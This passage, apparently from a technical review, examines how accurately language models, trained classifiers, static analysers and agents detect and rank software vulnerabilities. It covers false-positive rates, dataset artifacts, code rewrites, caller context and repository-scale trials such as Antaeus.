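In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 95.1% of the vulnerable functions in a 526-function PrimeVul test, but also 60% of the non-vulnerable ones. This false positive rate was lower for DeepSeek V4 Pro (28.5%) and for VulnLens, the study's own system (31.5%).

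A model that flags 60% of non-vulnerable functions cannot have a lift above 1.7 on rare vulnerabilities, even if it catches them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of recall to false positive rate is 1.6, close to that limit.

The static analyser Cppcheck, by contrast, caught only 17 of the 266 vulnerable functions but raised just one false alarm, a ratio of about 17. One false alarm is too few to estimate that ratio reliably. Still, an agent with a small budget might do better to start with Cppcheck's short list than with Gemini's long one.

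Splitting the work among several agents doesn't always solve the problem. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) has agents argue from different styles of reasoning and reports an average accuracy of 70.7% on the ten most common types of flaw in PrimeVul, compared with about 53% for two earlier agent systems. But in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), a system called MultiVer flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable samples and 86 of 102 repaired ones, which is no better than flagging samples at random.

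*Recall Without Discrimination* defends the tradeoff on the grounds that a missed vulnerability may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes some of an engineer's time. This is a reasonable argument for a detector that loses some precision to gain recall, but not for one that flags sound code as often as vulnerable code, because flagging every function would also catch the 18 vulnerabilities it missed.

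### The May 2026 test of frontier models

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on functions in C, Java and Python. The counts in their results imply 78 vulnerable samples and 72 non-vulnerable ones. They also tested their own security model, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, and argue for specialised models of this kind, so they have a clear interest in the comparison.

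| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Recall divided by false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 8.7 |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 2.0 |

The six general models had false positive rates of 15% to 46%. Of all the samples, 52% were vulnerable. Four of the models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) flagged 60% or more, but Codex 5.3 flagged only 50%, so Dahiya and colleagues' conclusion that every general model flags too much is slightly overstated.

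These models do much better here than most models do on PrimeVul's pairs, though the tests and the code differ. The results are still far from good enough for a large program. Codex 5.3 performs almost exactly like the loose detector in the section on base rates, which had a precision of 0.11% in the example program.

The company's own model had the fewest false alarms, but it found only two more vulnerabilities than Codex 5.3 and raised only four fewer false alarms. A different set of 150 samples could easily reverse that lead. The scoring also required the exact type of flaw, so a model that flagged a vulnerable function for a slightly wrong reason got no credit. That is appropriate for testing diagnosis, but it understates how many vulnerable functions the models would have shortlisted.

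None of the studies in this section covers the strongest models released in autumn 2026, so the current best scores may be higher.

### Training when vulnerabilities are rare

Training normally reduces the average error over all functions. If there are 300 sound functions for every vulnerable one, a model can get a very low average error while learning little about the vulnerable ones. This problem affects every model trained on realistic data, but balanced tests avoid it.

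*An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeBERT and a related model, GraphCodeBERT, on nine datasets. On one dataset, from the telephone software Asterisk, CodeBERT was 99.8% accurate but caught only four of the nine vulnerable functions in the test set.

They tried seven remedies. Three changed the training data, by discarding sound functions, repeating vulnerable ones or adding copies of vulnerable functions with renamed variables. Three changed how training counts errors, and the last simply moved the threshold afterwards. None was best on every measure:

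- Focal loss, which gives more weight to functions the model finds difficult, was usually best for precision.
- Two methods that give more weight to vulnerable functions as a group were best for recall.
- Repeating vulnerable functions usually gave the best F1.
- Discarding sound functions did worst. On Asterisk, it left so little training data that neither model found any of the nine.

A remedy can improve the ranking only if it changes the order of the functions, not just how many the model flags. On the QEMU data, focal loss raised CodeBERT's precision from 62% to 93% but cut its recall from 41% to 10%. A stricter threshold on the original model might have had much the same effect. Guo and colleagues don't report results at a fixed false positive rate, so their experiment doesn't show whether focal loss changed the order.

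When Ding and colleagues gave vulnerable functions up to 40 times as much weight in training, F1 rose somewhat, but the model still missed around 90% of them at the 0.5% false-positive limit. This suggests that the remedy mostly moves the classification threshold and does little to improve the ranking.

On Asterisk, CodeBERT raised one false alarm among roughly 2,600 functions, which gave it a precision of 80% and a lift of more than 200. This is a strong ranking result, but it rests on nine vulnerable functions from a single project, and because the split was random, the model may have trained on close relatives of the functions it found. In the chat program Pidgin, CodeBERT missed a vulnerability of a type absent from the training data under every remedy Guo and colleagues tried, and at least one remedy made it miss every vulnerability.

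Among these trained classifiers, larger models are not always better. Li and colleagues compared 18 models on data rebuilt from PrimeVul. Small models that had learned to predict how values and decisions in a program depend on each other, such as PDBERT, beat most of the much larger general code models.

The most recent full-scale result comes from Zhang and Chen, who merged BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul after correcting the labels. Their best model was CodeT5, a small model from 2021. It found 39.7% of the vulnerable functions with a precision of 44.7%, in a test set where about 3.4% of functions were vulnerable. Its false positive rate was therefore 1.7% and its lift was 13. Its ratio of recall to false positive rate was 23, about the same as CodeBERT's 22 in 2024, but it found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. In the example program, it would find about eight of the 20 vulnerable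 functions and raise some 1,700 false alarms. The true figures may be worse, because Zhang and Chen removed only copies that were identical, including the spacing, so the test set could still contain reformatted copies of training functions.

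## Experiments on what the models' verdicts depend on

A benchmark score measures how often a model is right, but not why. A model may flag a vulnerable function because it detected the flaw, or because the function is long and full of pointers, and both count as hits. To distinguish these cases, researchers change one thing, such as the names in the code or the amount of surrounding code, and check whether the verdict changes.

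### Replacing the code with 23 numbers

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, described each function in PrimeVul with 23 numbers, such as the number of local variables, loops, `goto` statements and pointer operations. They trained a conventional classifier on these numbers alone, which took ten minutes without a graphics processor, and compared it with five fine-tuned language models. They also tested two general models, without fine-tuning, on 2,000 of the functions.

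| Method | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 20.7% | 13.3% |
| Code metrics only | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| PDBERT | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.6% | 13.2% |
| LineVul | 18.5% | 11.7% |
| StarCoder 2 | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guessing | 4.4% | 2.3% |

The gap between UniXcoder and the metrics is well within the margin of error. A classifier that used only the number of local variables reached more than 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 metrics.

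The metrics classifier can't follow data through a function or determine whether a length check is in the right place. It does as well as the fine-tuned models, so their scores are no evidence that they can do either. This result also helps explain the low scores on paired tests, because a one-line repair barely changes the metrics and, as *Reva* points out, a detector that relies on such features tends to give both versions the same label.

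Two methods can reach the same score in different ways, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that the models use the same information as the metrics. They could recover most of the metrics from the models' internal activity. Adding the metrics as extra input changed the models' F1 by less than 0.14 points on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the two kinds of information overlap. This is weak evidence that the models rely on that information, because they already encoded most of the metrics and would have gained little from receiving them again, whatever they relied on.

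In their best test, Weissberg and colleagues took the previous and next versions of each function from the project's history and checked whether the model's score changed with the metrics. Changes in the metrics explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's score changes, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but almost none for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which are more than 50 times larger. The two larger models were no better at finding vulnerabilities, so the researchers suspect that these models use other simple features, a plausible but untested explanation.

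They call the link in the smaller models causal, which is a little too strong. A real commit changes many things at once, and the next version of a vulnerable function is often the repaired one, so the removal of the flaw could explain some of the score changes.

### Longer functions

If verdicts depend on function length, detection scores should vary with it. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six general models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on functions in four length groups, from under 30 lines to 90 or more. Each group had equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions. F1 rose with length, and they suggest that longer functions give a model more context or more obvious signs of a flaw.

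F1 could also rise with function length because the models flag a larger share of long functions. Flagging every function in a balanced set gives an F1 of 67%, and the six models averaged 65% on C. They caught about 86% of the vulnerable C functions in the most common categories of flaw, so they probably flagged nearly 80% of the non-vulnerable ones too. If they flagged an even larger share of long functions, F1 would rise towards 67% without the models getting any better at telling vulnerable functions from non-vulnerable ones. The recall and false positive rate for each length group would show which explanation is right.

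### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Another test is to rewrite a function so that it looks different but behaves the same. The correct verdict stays the same, so if the model's verdict changes, the model was responding to something other than the flaw.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied ten such edits, and a random mixture of them, to the test functions of six fine-tuned models. On Devign, where the models started with an accuracy of 63% to 69%, some edits mattered far more than others:

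| Edit | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rename the function or its parameters, remove comments, or add white space | About 1 or less |
| Change the order of the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Paste code from the training set in as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Define another function and call it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

The average loss was only 2.5 points, but many verdicts could still have changed, because wrong verdicts that became right would cancel out right ones that became wrong.

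The usual remedy is to include rewritten functions in the training data. When Risse and Böhme trained and tested models on the same edit, the models recovered about two thirds of the lost performance on both datasets. When they trained on one edit and tested on another, the models did worse than those trained without any rewritten functions. The models had apparently learned to ignore only the edit they were trained on rather than appearance in general.

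Accuracy is an imperfect measure of ranking, though. Risse and Böhme applied each edit to every test function. If an edit raises all the scores by a similar amount, the model produces more false alarms but the order stays the same. A shortlist would get worse only if the edit moved some functions past others.

Names matter more when they are misleading. Wu and colleagues gave functions names that suggested the wrong verdict, and both the general models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder lost accuracy. UniXcoder was also one of the models that Risse and Böhme tested, and those models lost little accuracy with random names. A model may therefore stay accurate without informative names but still be misled by false ones. Wu and colleagues also misled all the models by adding a call to a function that normally makes input safe, but at a point where it did not remove the flaw.

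Such edits reduced accuracy much more for some general models than for others. Across six kinds of edit, accuracy fell by an average of 4% of its original value for GPT-4o and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini had the best F1 of the general models on unedited code.

Newer agents have a similar weakness. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, gave agents a whole codebase and asked for an input that would crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The researchers first noticed that an agent could find a flaw in one version of a program and miss it in the next. In the networking library Mongoose, for example, a programmer had moved some code for copying and sending data into its own function. This changed neither the flaw nor the program's behaviour, but the agent followed false leads until its budget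 ran out.

Zhu and colleagues then collected 21 common kinds of refactoring (changes to how code is organised) from real commits and applied them to other programs. They checked the refactored programs with each project's tests, with fuzzing, and by confirming that the original crash still occurred. Across seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol which refactoring they had used raised its success rate by only 3.5 percentage points.

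The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. The results show that an agent's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the code is sound, even when the agent uses a strong model. They don't show how much refactoring would change a ranking, because finding a crashing input is much harder than giving a verdict or a score.

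### What the function leaves out

The code of a function may not contain the answer at all. In this invented example, two functions in a network program both use `put_field`:

```c
void put_field(char *dst, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(dst, src, len);              /* copies len bytes */
}

void read_name(struct packet *p) {
    char buf[64];
    if (p->len > sizeof(buf)) return;   /* rejects long fields */
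    put_field(buf, p->data, p->len);
}

void read_status(struct packet *p) {
    char buf[64];
    put_field(buf, p->data, p->len);    /* no check */
}
```

Suppose an attacker sends a packet with 200 bytes of data. `read_name` rejects it, but `read_status` passes it to `put_field`, which writes 136 bytes past the end of `buf`. `put_field` is therefore safe in a program that contains only `read_name`, but an attacker can use it to overwrite memory if the program also contains `read_status`. A model given only `put_field` receives the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts.

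The label is just as arbitrary, because it depends on where the developers put the fix. If they add the missing check to `read_status`, a dataset built from fixing commits will label `read_status` vulnerable and `put_field` sound. If they instead give `put_field` a buffer-size parameter and check the length there, the dataset will label `put_field` vulnerable, and possibly both of its callers, because the same commit has to change them.

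Risse and colleagues measured how common this dependence is. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul label vulnerable. They judged that 151 were vulnerable, and that establishing this required information from outside the function in every case. In most cases the missing information was what another function does or which arguments the callers pass. The researchers also managed to invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable for 82 of the 90 functions they tried that were labelled non-vulnerable.

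These results show that a function's text alone can't establish whether the function is vulnerable, but it could still support a useful estimate. Many functions would crash if a caller passed them a bad pointer, and the 82 successes show only that such callers are possible, not that they are likely. If 3% of functions like `put_field` had a caller that forgets the check, the best score anyone could give `put_field` from its text alone would be 3%. Calling all such functions "vulnerable" would be wrong 97 times out of 100, but in a program where 0.02% of functions are vulnerable, the group would have a lift of 150.

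### How well word counts score

If the functions don't contain enough information to show whether they are vulnerable, something else must explain the high scores on older benchmarks. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, as Walden and colleagues had done for PHP files. Training and testing took half an hour on a laptop.

| Dataset | F1 with word counts | Best published F1 |
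|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 11% | 48% |

On BigVul and Devign, a detector that uses only word counts scores almost as well as the best detectors, so a high score there doesn't require understanding how the code works. But word counts are almost useless on DiverseVul, where flagging every function would give an F1 of about 10%, so the model that reached 48% must have used something else. That could have been the structure of the code or another accidental pattern in the dataset.

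Such accidents can be as simple as a buffer size. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* found that certain buffer sizes in an older dataset appeared only in vulnerable samples or only in sound ones. A linear classifier that counted short word sequences did better on that dataset than VulDeePecker, a neural network designed for it.

### Adding callers and callees

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on vulnerabilities from real C, C++ and Python projects. Each model judged a function alone, then with the functions it calls (its callees), and then with the functions that call it (its callers).

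One of their examples, from the Git library libgit2, shows why this should help. A function that reads network messages reports success on an empty message but returns no data. That is harmless if the caller checks for missing data, but one caller tries to use the data without checking, which crashes the program. Neither function looks clearly wrong on its own.

But the extra code did not help. The table shows the share of vulnerable functions that each model flagged, comparing the same functions with and without the additions:

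| Model | Without callees | With callees | Without callers | With callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95.5% | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% | 84.2% | 87.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% | 54.0% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

The only two statistically significant changes are losses, one for GPT-4.1 Mini when given callees and the other for GPT-5 Mini when given callers. In C, the extra code also roughly doubled the input's length and therefore its cost.

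Lira and colleagues tested only vulnerable functions, a serious limitation that they acknowledge in describing their measures. False alarms were impossible, so precision was 100% by construction, and a program that always answers "vulnerable" would have had a perfect score. Gemini's F1 of 99% on functions alone therefore doesn't show how many functions without vulnerabilities it would flag.

The losses may also not be as bad as they look, because this test had no functions whose callers do the necessary checks. Helping the model clear such functions should be the main benefit of showing it a caller. If seeing callees cut GPT-4.1 Mini's false positive rate from 60% to 20% while its recall fell from 74% to 54%, its ratio of recall to false positive rate would more than double, from 1.2 to 2.7. Those false positive rates are invented, but nothing in the study rules them out. A fair test needs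 sound functions too. VulAgent's paired test, in which surrounding code did raise the score, includes them, as do the experiments on Antaeus's context in the next section.

A model given the right code may still use it incorrectly. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traces the causes of false alarms in tools that analyse whole projects. Some occurred because the model overlooked code that had already made the input safe. Others depended on an impossible order of execution, and one involved two functions that never run in the same build of the program. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites Steenhoek and colleagues, who similarly argue that models fail to connect a check to the operation it protects.

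A model can also reach a correct verdict through wrong reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning behind 30.3% of models' correct verdicts. In Lira and colleagues' study, by contrast, the person who graded the explanations gave 928 of 986 full marks for correctness. The two studies used different functions and grading methods, so the difference is hard to interpret. Lira and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen public reports of these vulnerabilities in training, in which case a good explanation could come from memory.

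### A poor verdict can be a useful priority

These experiments are evidence against relying on a model to declare a function vulnerable or sound. But CodeBERT's results on PrimeVul showed that a model can pick out risky code even if it can barely recognise a repair.

Weissberg and colleagues' results support this. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision on the way down a ranking, was 13.8% for the metrics classifier and 2.3% for a random order. Although the classifier can't recognise any flaws, its ranking is about six times better than chance by this measure.

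Flagging a recently repaired function is a failure when the model is giving a verdict, but it may be reasonable when the model is making a shortlist. Risse and Böhme's models wrongly flagged an average of 13% of the ordinary non-vulnerable functions and 65% of the repaired ones. The exact figures are doubtful, because they don't agree with the accuracies in the same table, but the gap is very large. A recently repaired function may still deserve a place on a shortlist because it probably does risky work, and the repair may be incomplete or a related function may lack the same check. In the Mozilla record, components with an earlier security fix were about 13 times as likely as the average component to need one in the following months. Nobody has shown that the same holds for single functions, so this is an argument by analogy.

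Ranking by surface cues has limits, however. Some of the six-fold gain probably comes from favouring long functions, which take more effort to inspect, just as complexity metrics favoured long files in Firefox. Surface cues are also unlikely to flag a short, tidy function that lacks a permission check, like the one in libvirt. And if counting variables and loops works as well as a fine-tuned model, an agent should rank by the counts, which take almost no compute, and save its compute for studying the top-ranked functions.

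### How to tell the two readings apart

It should be possible to find out whether a model's score contains anything beyond surface cues, and whether that matters for a shortlist. Four experiments would help:

- **Matched functions.** Compare each vulnerable function with sound ones of the same length and complexity from the same project. If the model can no longer rank the vulnerable one higher, its earlier success came from those features.
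- **Rewritten programs.** Rank all the functions in a program, refactor the program without changing its behaviour, and rank them again. What matters is whether the vulnerable functions keep their places, not whether individual verdicts change.
- **Changed callers.** Keep a function such as `put_field` the same and add or remove the check in its caller. A model that sees both functions should give a higher score only when the check is missing. Testing both versions would expose false alarms, which Lira and colleagues' design could not.
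- **Equal budgets.** Give an agent one shortlist from the model and another from code metrics, allow the same spending on each, and count the confirmed vulnerabilities.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) partly addresses what the models' verdicts depend on. It compares models trained on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions with models trained on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, then tests both on rewritten code. It also relates their performance to how much text each repair changed. A model that does well only when the repair changed a lot of text is probably responding to the text rather than to the vulnerability.

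The experiments could easily have different results. A model might fail the ones with matched functions and changed callers, which would make its verdicts worthless, but still produce a shortlist that saves money.

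## Trials on whole repositories with known vulnerabilities

Tests on single functions leave out the search itself. To include it, researchers take an old version of a real project with a recorded vulnerability and check whether a system can find it. A trial usually goes like this:

1. Restore the project's code to its state just before the fixing commit.
2. Give the system the whole repository, often with the type of flaw to look for.
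3. Compare its findings with the known location and, in stricter trials, with the known cause.
4. Count all other findings as false alarms.

As in the retrospective studies, a finding that correctly describes an unrecorded vulnerability counts as a false alarm, so the measured precision is a lower bound. Recall is measured only against the recorded vulnerabilities.

### An early test on the Linux kernel

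In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a file-sharing server in the Linux kernel. Heelan had already manually found a use-after-free flaw there, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The model had no tools. Its prompt contained the code, named the type of flaw and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

With about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. It found no bug in 66 runs and raised 28 false alarms, so about 22% of its reports were correct. (The published counts add up to 102.) With about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only one of 100 runs, and Heelan put the ratio of correct to incorrect reports at about 1 to 50. Increasing the amount of code less than fourfold therefore reduced both recall and precision by a factor of roughly ten.

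One of the runs on the larger input also reported a similar flaw in the code that logs users off. Heelan hadn't known about it, and it became CVE-2025-37899. Scoring the runs only against the known flaw would have made this report a false alarm.

The choice of code made the test much easier than a real search. Heelan started from the function that handles one type of request and followed its calls three levels down, the depth needed to include all the code relevant to the flaw. The selected code made up less than 0.01% of the kernel. Today's models are much stronger than o3, but someone or something still has to choose which code they analyze closely.

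### Ranking functions by their names

In Antaeus, a language model makes that choice by ranking functions from their signatures and the names of the functions they call, without access to the code inside them. Armillotta and colleagues tested the system on 35 C and C++ repositories, each with one known flaw. The flaw was improper access control in 20 of them and exposure of sensitive information in the other 15. They ran each repository through the system twice, once for each type of flaw, so the runs did not reveal which type was present.

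| | Access control pass | Information exposure pass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files left after the keyword filter, out of 54,462 | 6,668 | 12,547 | 19,215 |
| Functions considered in those files | 85,332 | 101,527 | 186,859 |
| Functions on the shortlists | 2,977 | 3,135 | 6,112 |

The shortlists included all 35 vulnerable functions. The share of vulnerable functions rose from about 0.019% in the full repositories to 0.57% in the shortlists, a lift of about 31. This is one of the more realistic tests of a ranking because the starting rate is close to the example program's 0.02% and far below PrimeVul's 2.7%.

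The lift was much lower in most individual repositories. One very large repository supplied 39% of all the functions considered, and the model shortlisted only a small fraction of them. In the pass that matched each repository's flaw, the median lift was about 10. The lift ranged from 1.6, where 56 of 89 functions made the shortlist, to 235, where 124 of 29,128 did.

However, these figures leave out the effect of the keyword filter, which had already discarded 77% to 88% of the files without losing a flaw. Armillotta and colleagues don't report how many functions the discarded files contained, but the lift over the whole repositories must be higher than 31.

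A perfect score on 35 flaws is also compatible with a true recall of about 90%. Memorisation could have raised the score, since 28 of the flaws came from an existing dataset, ReposVul, and had been public for years. The models' training data may have included security advisories that named the vulnerable functions. But the functions containing the other seven flaws also made the shortlists, and those flaws became public after the training data ended.

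Armillotta and colleagues report how long each shortlist was but not where the vulnerable function ranked in it, so the trial provides no precision at k. In the relevant pass, the shortlists had 8 to 1,079 functions, with a median of 78. An agent that could study only 20 functions from a shortlist of 78 would have a 26% chance of including the vulnerable one if it picked at random. Its chance could be much better or worse if it followed the ranking.

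It also includes no comparison with simpler rankings. Names and calls indicate what kind of work a function does, much as imports did for Mozilla's components, and that may be enough to find code that handles permissions or private data. Comparing the shortlist with one of the same length from LEOPARD or a stricter keyword search would show how much the language model adds.

### From a shortlist to an explanation

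After the ranking, Antaeus analyzes each function on the shortlist. The model receives the function's code, the code of the functions it calls directly, and the definitions of the constants, macros and types it uses. It also receives a summary of the repository, which an agent writes once per project. The summary covers what the software is for, who can use it, what it needs to protect, what information it reveals and where its trust boundaries are.

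The model lists the security-sensitive operations in the function and the conditions that make each one safe. If a condition doesn't hold, the function counts as a finding. For example, the libvirt function that lacked a check for read-only callers changes the timeout, which is safe only if the caller has write access.

A last step removes complaints that apply equally to similar code elsewhere in the project. For each unmet condition, Antaeus finds similar operations in the same repository and calculates:

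coverage = similar operations with the same unmet condition / all similar operations found

If there are enough similar operations and coverage is high, Antaeus treats the complaint as describing a normal practice of the project and drops it. With Claude Opus 4.7, this cut false alarms from 2,309 to 1,732 without losing a correct finding.

Armillotta and colleagues counted a flaw as found only if the system named the right place and the right reason. They ran each system three times. Their totals include every flaw found in at least one run, while their false alarm counts are averages per run. This slightly inflates precision, so the table also shows the average number of flaws found per run.

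| System | Found in any of three runs | Found per run | Other findings per run | Precision per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 | 1.0% |
| Functions alone, Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 | 0.4% |
| Agent, Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 | 0.6% |
| Agent with the shortlist, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 | 0.6% |
| Agent, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 | 1.6% |
| Agent with the shortlist, Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 | 0.6% |

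Antaeus found more flaws, with fewer false alarms, than the same model reading the same functions alone. With GPT-5.4, Antaeus found 14 flaws and had 3,606 other findings, while the model reading functions alone found 8 flaws and had 5,516 other findings.

Most of the gain in precision came from the ranking, although the detailed analysis takes far more computation per function. Before the model read any function bodies, 0.57% of the shortlisted functions were vulnerable, and the detailed analysis raised precision to about 1%. The comparison is rough because one function can produce several findings and the analysis got credit only for correct explanations.

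Giving a shortlist to agents that could explore the repository by themselves had mixed results. Opus 4.7 found 13 flaws in total with the shortlist and 5 without it, and Opus 4.8 found 9 with it and 7 without, which suggests that the shortlist helps. But on average per run, Opus 4.8 found slightly fewer flaws with the shortlist and raised more than twice as many false alarms.

One of the three Opus 4.7 runs without the shortlist appears to have returned nothing for any of the 28 older repositories, since the agent's lowest false alarm count across those runs was zero for every repository. Excluding that run, the agent found about 3.2 flaws per run without the shortlist, still only half of the 6.3 it found with the shortlist.

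Armillotta and colleagues attribute the agents' low recall to stopping early and studying only part of the shortlist, whereas Antaeus studies all of it. If they are right, a shortlist's value depends a lot on whether the agent works through all of it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found none of the 35 flaws with GPT-5.4, with or without the shortlist.

With Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 9 flaws when given functions alone, 11 when also given the surrounding code, 13 when given the repository summary instead, and 20 when given both. The gain from both together was larger than the two separate gains combined. Antaeus needed the summary to find the libvirt flaw. Unlike Lira and colleagues' test, these runs also included sound functions.

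Antaeus cost about $530 in model usage for all 35 repositories, or about 9 cents per shortlisted function. The Opus 4.7 agent without the shortlist cost about $290 and the function-only analysis about $40. Armillotta and colleagues calculate the cost per flaw found as $27 for Antaeus, $58 for the agent and $4 for the function-only analysis.

Checking the findings would cost far more than producing them. At the hypothetical price of $10 per finding used earlier, checking a run of Antaeus would cost about $17,500, or $1,000 per flaw. The function-only analysis would cost about $2,800 per flaw to check, and the Opus 4.8 agent without the shortlist about $600. The agent has the lowest checking cost per flaw, but it finds only four flaws per run, so a team that wants to find most of the flaws would still have to choose Antaeus.

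The sample is small and covers only two types of flaw, both specified in advance. Searching for ten types would require ten passes, each with new false alarms.

### Simple metrics as a guide for fuzzers

A larger trial, *SoK: Where to Fuzz?* (Weissberg, Imgrund and colleagues, 2024), compares several ways of ranking the same functions. Fuzzers usually explore as much of a program as they can, but some can concentrate on chosen parts. To find out how best to choose those parts, the researchers reproduced 1,621 crashes in 97 C and C++ projects. The crashes came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

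For each crash, they took the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running or waiting for another function to return when the program crashed. They then ranked all the project's functions with each method and checked how high the functions in the trace placed. They did not run the fuzzers on the chosen functions, so the comparison measures only the rankings.

Their measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit to hits near the top. A hit in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.25 for fifteenth. The total for the first k places is then divided by the best total that any ranking could achieve. When k was 25 or more, the methods fell into four groups:

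| Group | Ways of ranking functions |
|---|---|
| Best | LEOPARD's vulnerability score, LEOPARD's complexity score |
| Second | Number of automatic memory-error checks, CodeT5+, ReVeal, date of last change |
| Third | Warnings from the static analysers Cppcheck and Rats |
| Last | LineVul, random order |

The models CodeT5+, ReVeal and LineVul, which are trained on labelled vulnerabilities, all did worse than LEOPARD's simple counts. The function with LEOPARD's highest vulnerability score was in the stack trace for 13% of the crashes, which is a good result for a single guess in a whole project.

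LineVul did no better than random order, although it had done very well on BigVul. The researchers had standardised the code's formatting before giving it to LineVul, and they suspect the model had learned to rely on formatting.

The order of the methods changed for very short lists, which matter most to an agent with a small budget. In the top four places, counting memory-error checks did better than CodeT5+ and ReVeal, and ranking by date of last change did worse, although all four methods were in the same group for longer lists. An earlier study had found that recent changes introduced about four in five of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds, but in a busy project too many functions have changed recently for the date alone to identify the faulty one.

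The labels in *Where to Fuzz?* may favour complexity metrics. A typical trace has seven functions, and any of them counts as a hit, even if the error is in another function in the trace or outside it. Large functions that do much of a program's work probably appear in many traces. LEOPARD's ranking worked well for some types of crash, such as overflows in dynamically allocated memory, and hardly at all for others, such as overflows on the stack. It may be of little use for missing permission checks like those in Antaeus's test, because these don't usually crash a program.

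The trained models were also small. LineVul has 125 million parameters and CodeT5+ has 220 million. The result is a good reason to include simple metrics in any comparison, but it doesn't show how a current general-purpose model would rank these functions.

### Agents that choose what to read

Coding agents can search a project without a separate ranking step. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* compares two of them, Codex and Claude Code, with four traditional static analysers and five specialised tools that use language models. The agents' prompts specified which type of flaw to look for.

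The first part used 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. The second part used current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, where nobody knew in advance what the tools would find. Here are four of the tools, with IRIS tested only on Java:

| Tool | Recall on known flaws | Precision on known flaws | Warnings judged real in current projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62% | 46% | 80% |
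| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 31% | 21% |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | 31% | 7% | 21% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 3% | 15% |

These precisions are far higher than Antaeus's 1%, partly because of how the researchers counted false alarms. On the known flaws, they counted a wrong warning only if it involved a file known to be vulnerable. They ignored warnings about the rest of the project, so the usual argument that measured precision is a lower bound doesn't apply.

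The results on current projects avoid this problem, but they depend on who judged the warnings. The researchers had Codex judge up to 300 of each tool's warnings per project, including Codex's own, which could be a serious conflict of interest. For each tool and project, two people then rechecked up to five warnings that Codex had judged real and five it had judged false. Codex reported only 44 warnings in total, so this check should have covered nearly all of them. Across all tools, the two people agreed with 94% of the judgments they rechecked.

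Codex had high precision, with 35 of its 44 warnings being real, but it averaged fewer than two warnings per project, and its recall on the current projects is unknown. Claude Code reported 131 warnings, of which 28 were real. Codex also made more tool calls per warning, about 32 compared with 21, which suggests that it checked possible vulnerabilities more thoroughly before reporting them.

The type of flaw probably explains much of the difference from the Antaeus trial, where Codex with GPT-5.4 found nothing. Most of the flaws here follow familiar patterns, such as memory that a program never releases or unchecked input that reaches a database or file name. An agent can search for the operations involved in these flaws, but it has much less to search for when the flaw is a missing permission check.

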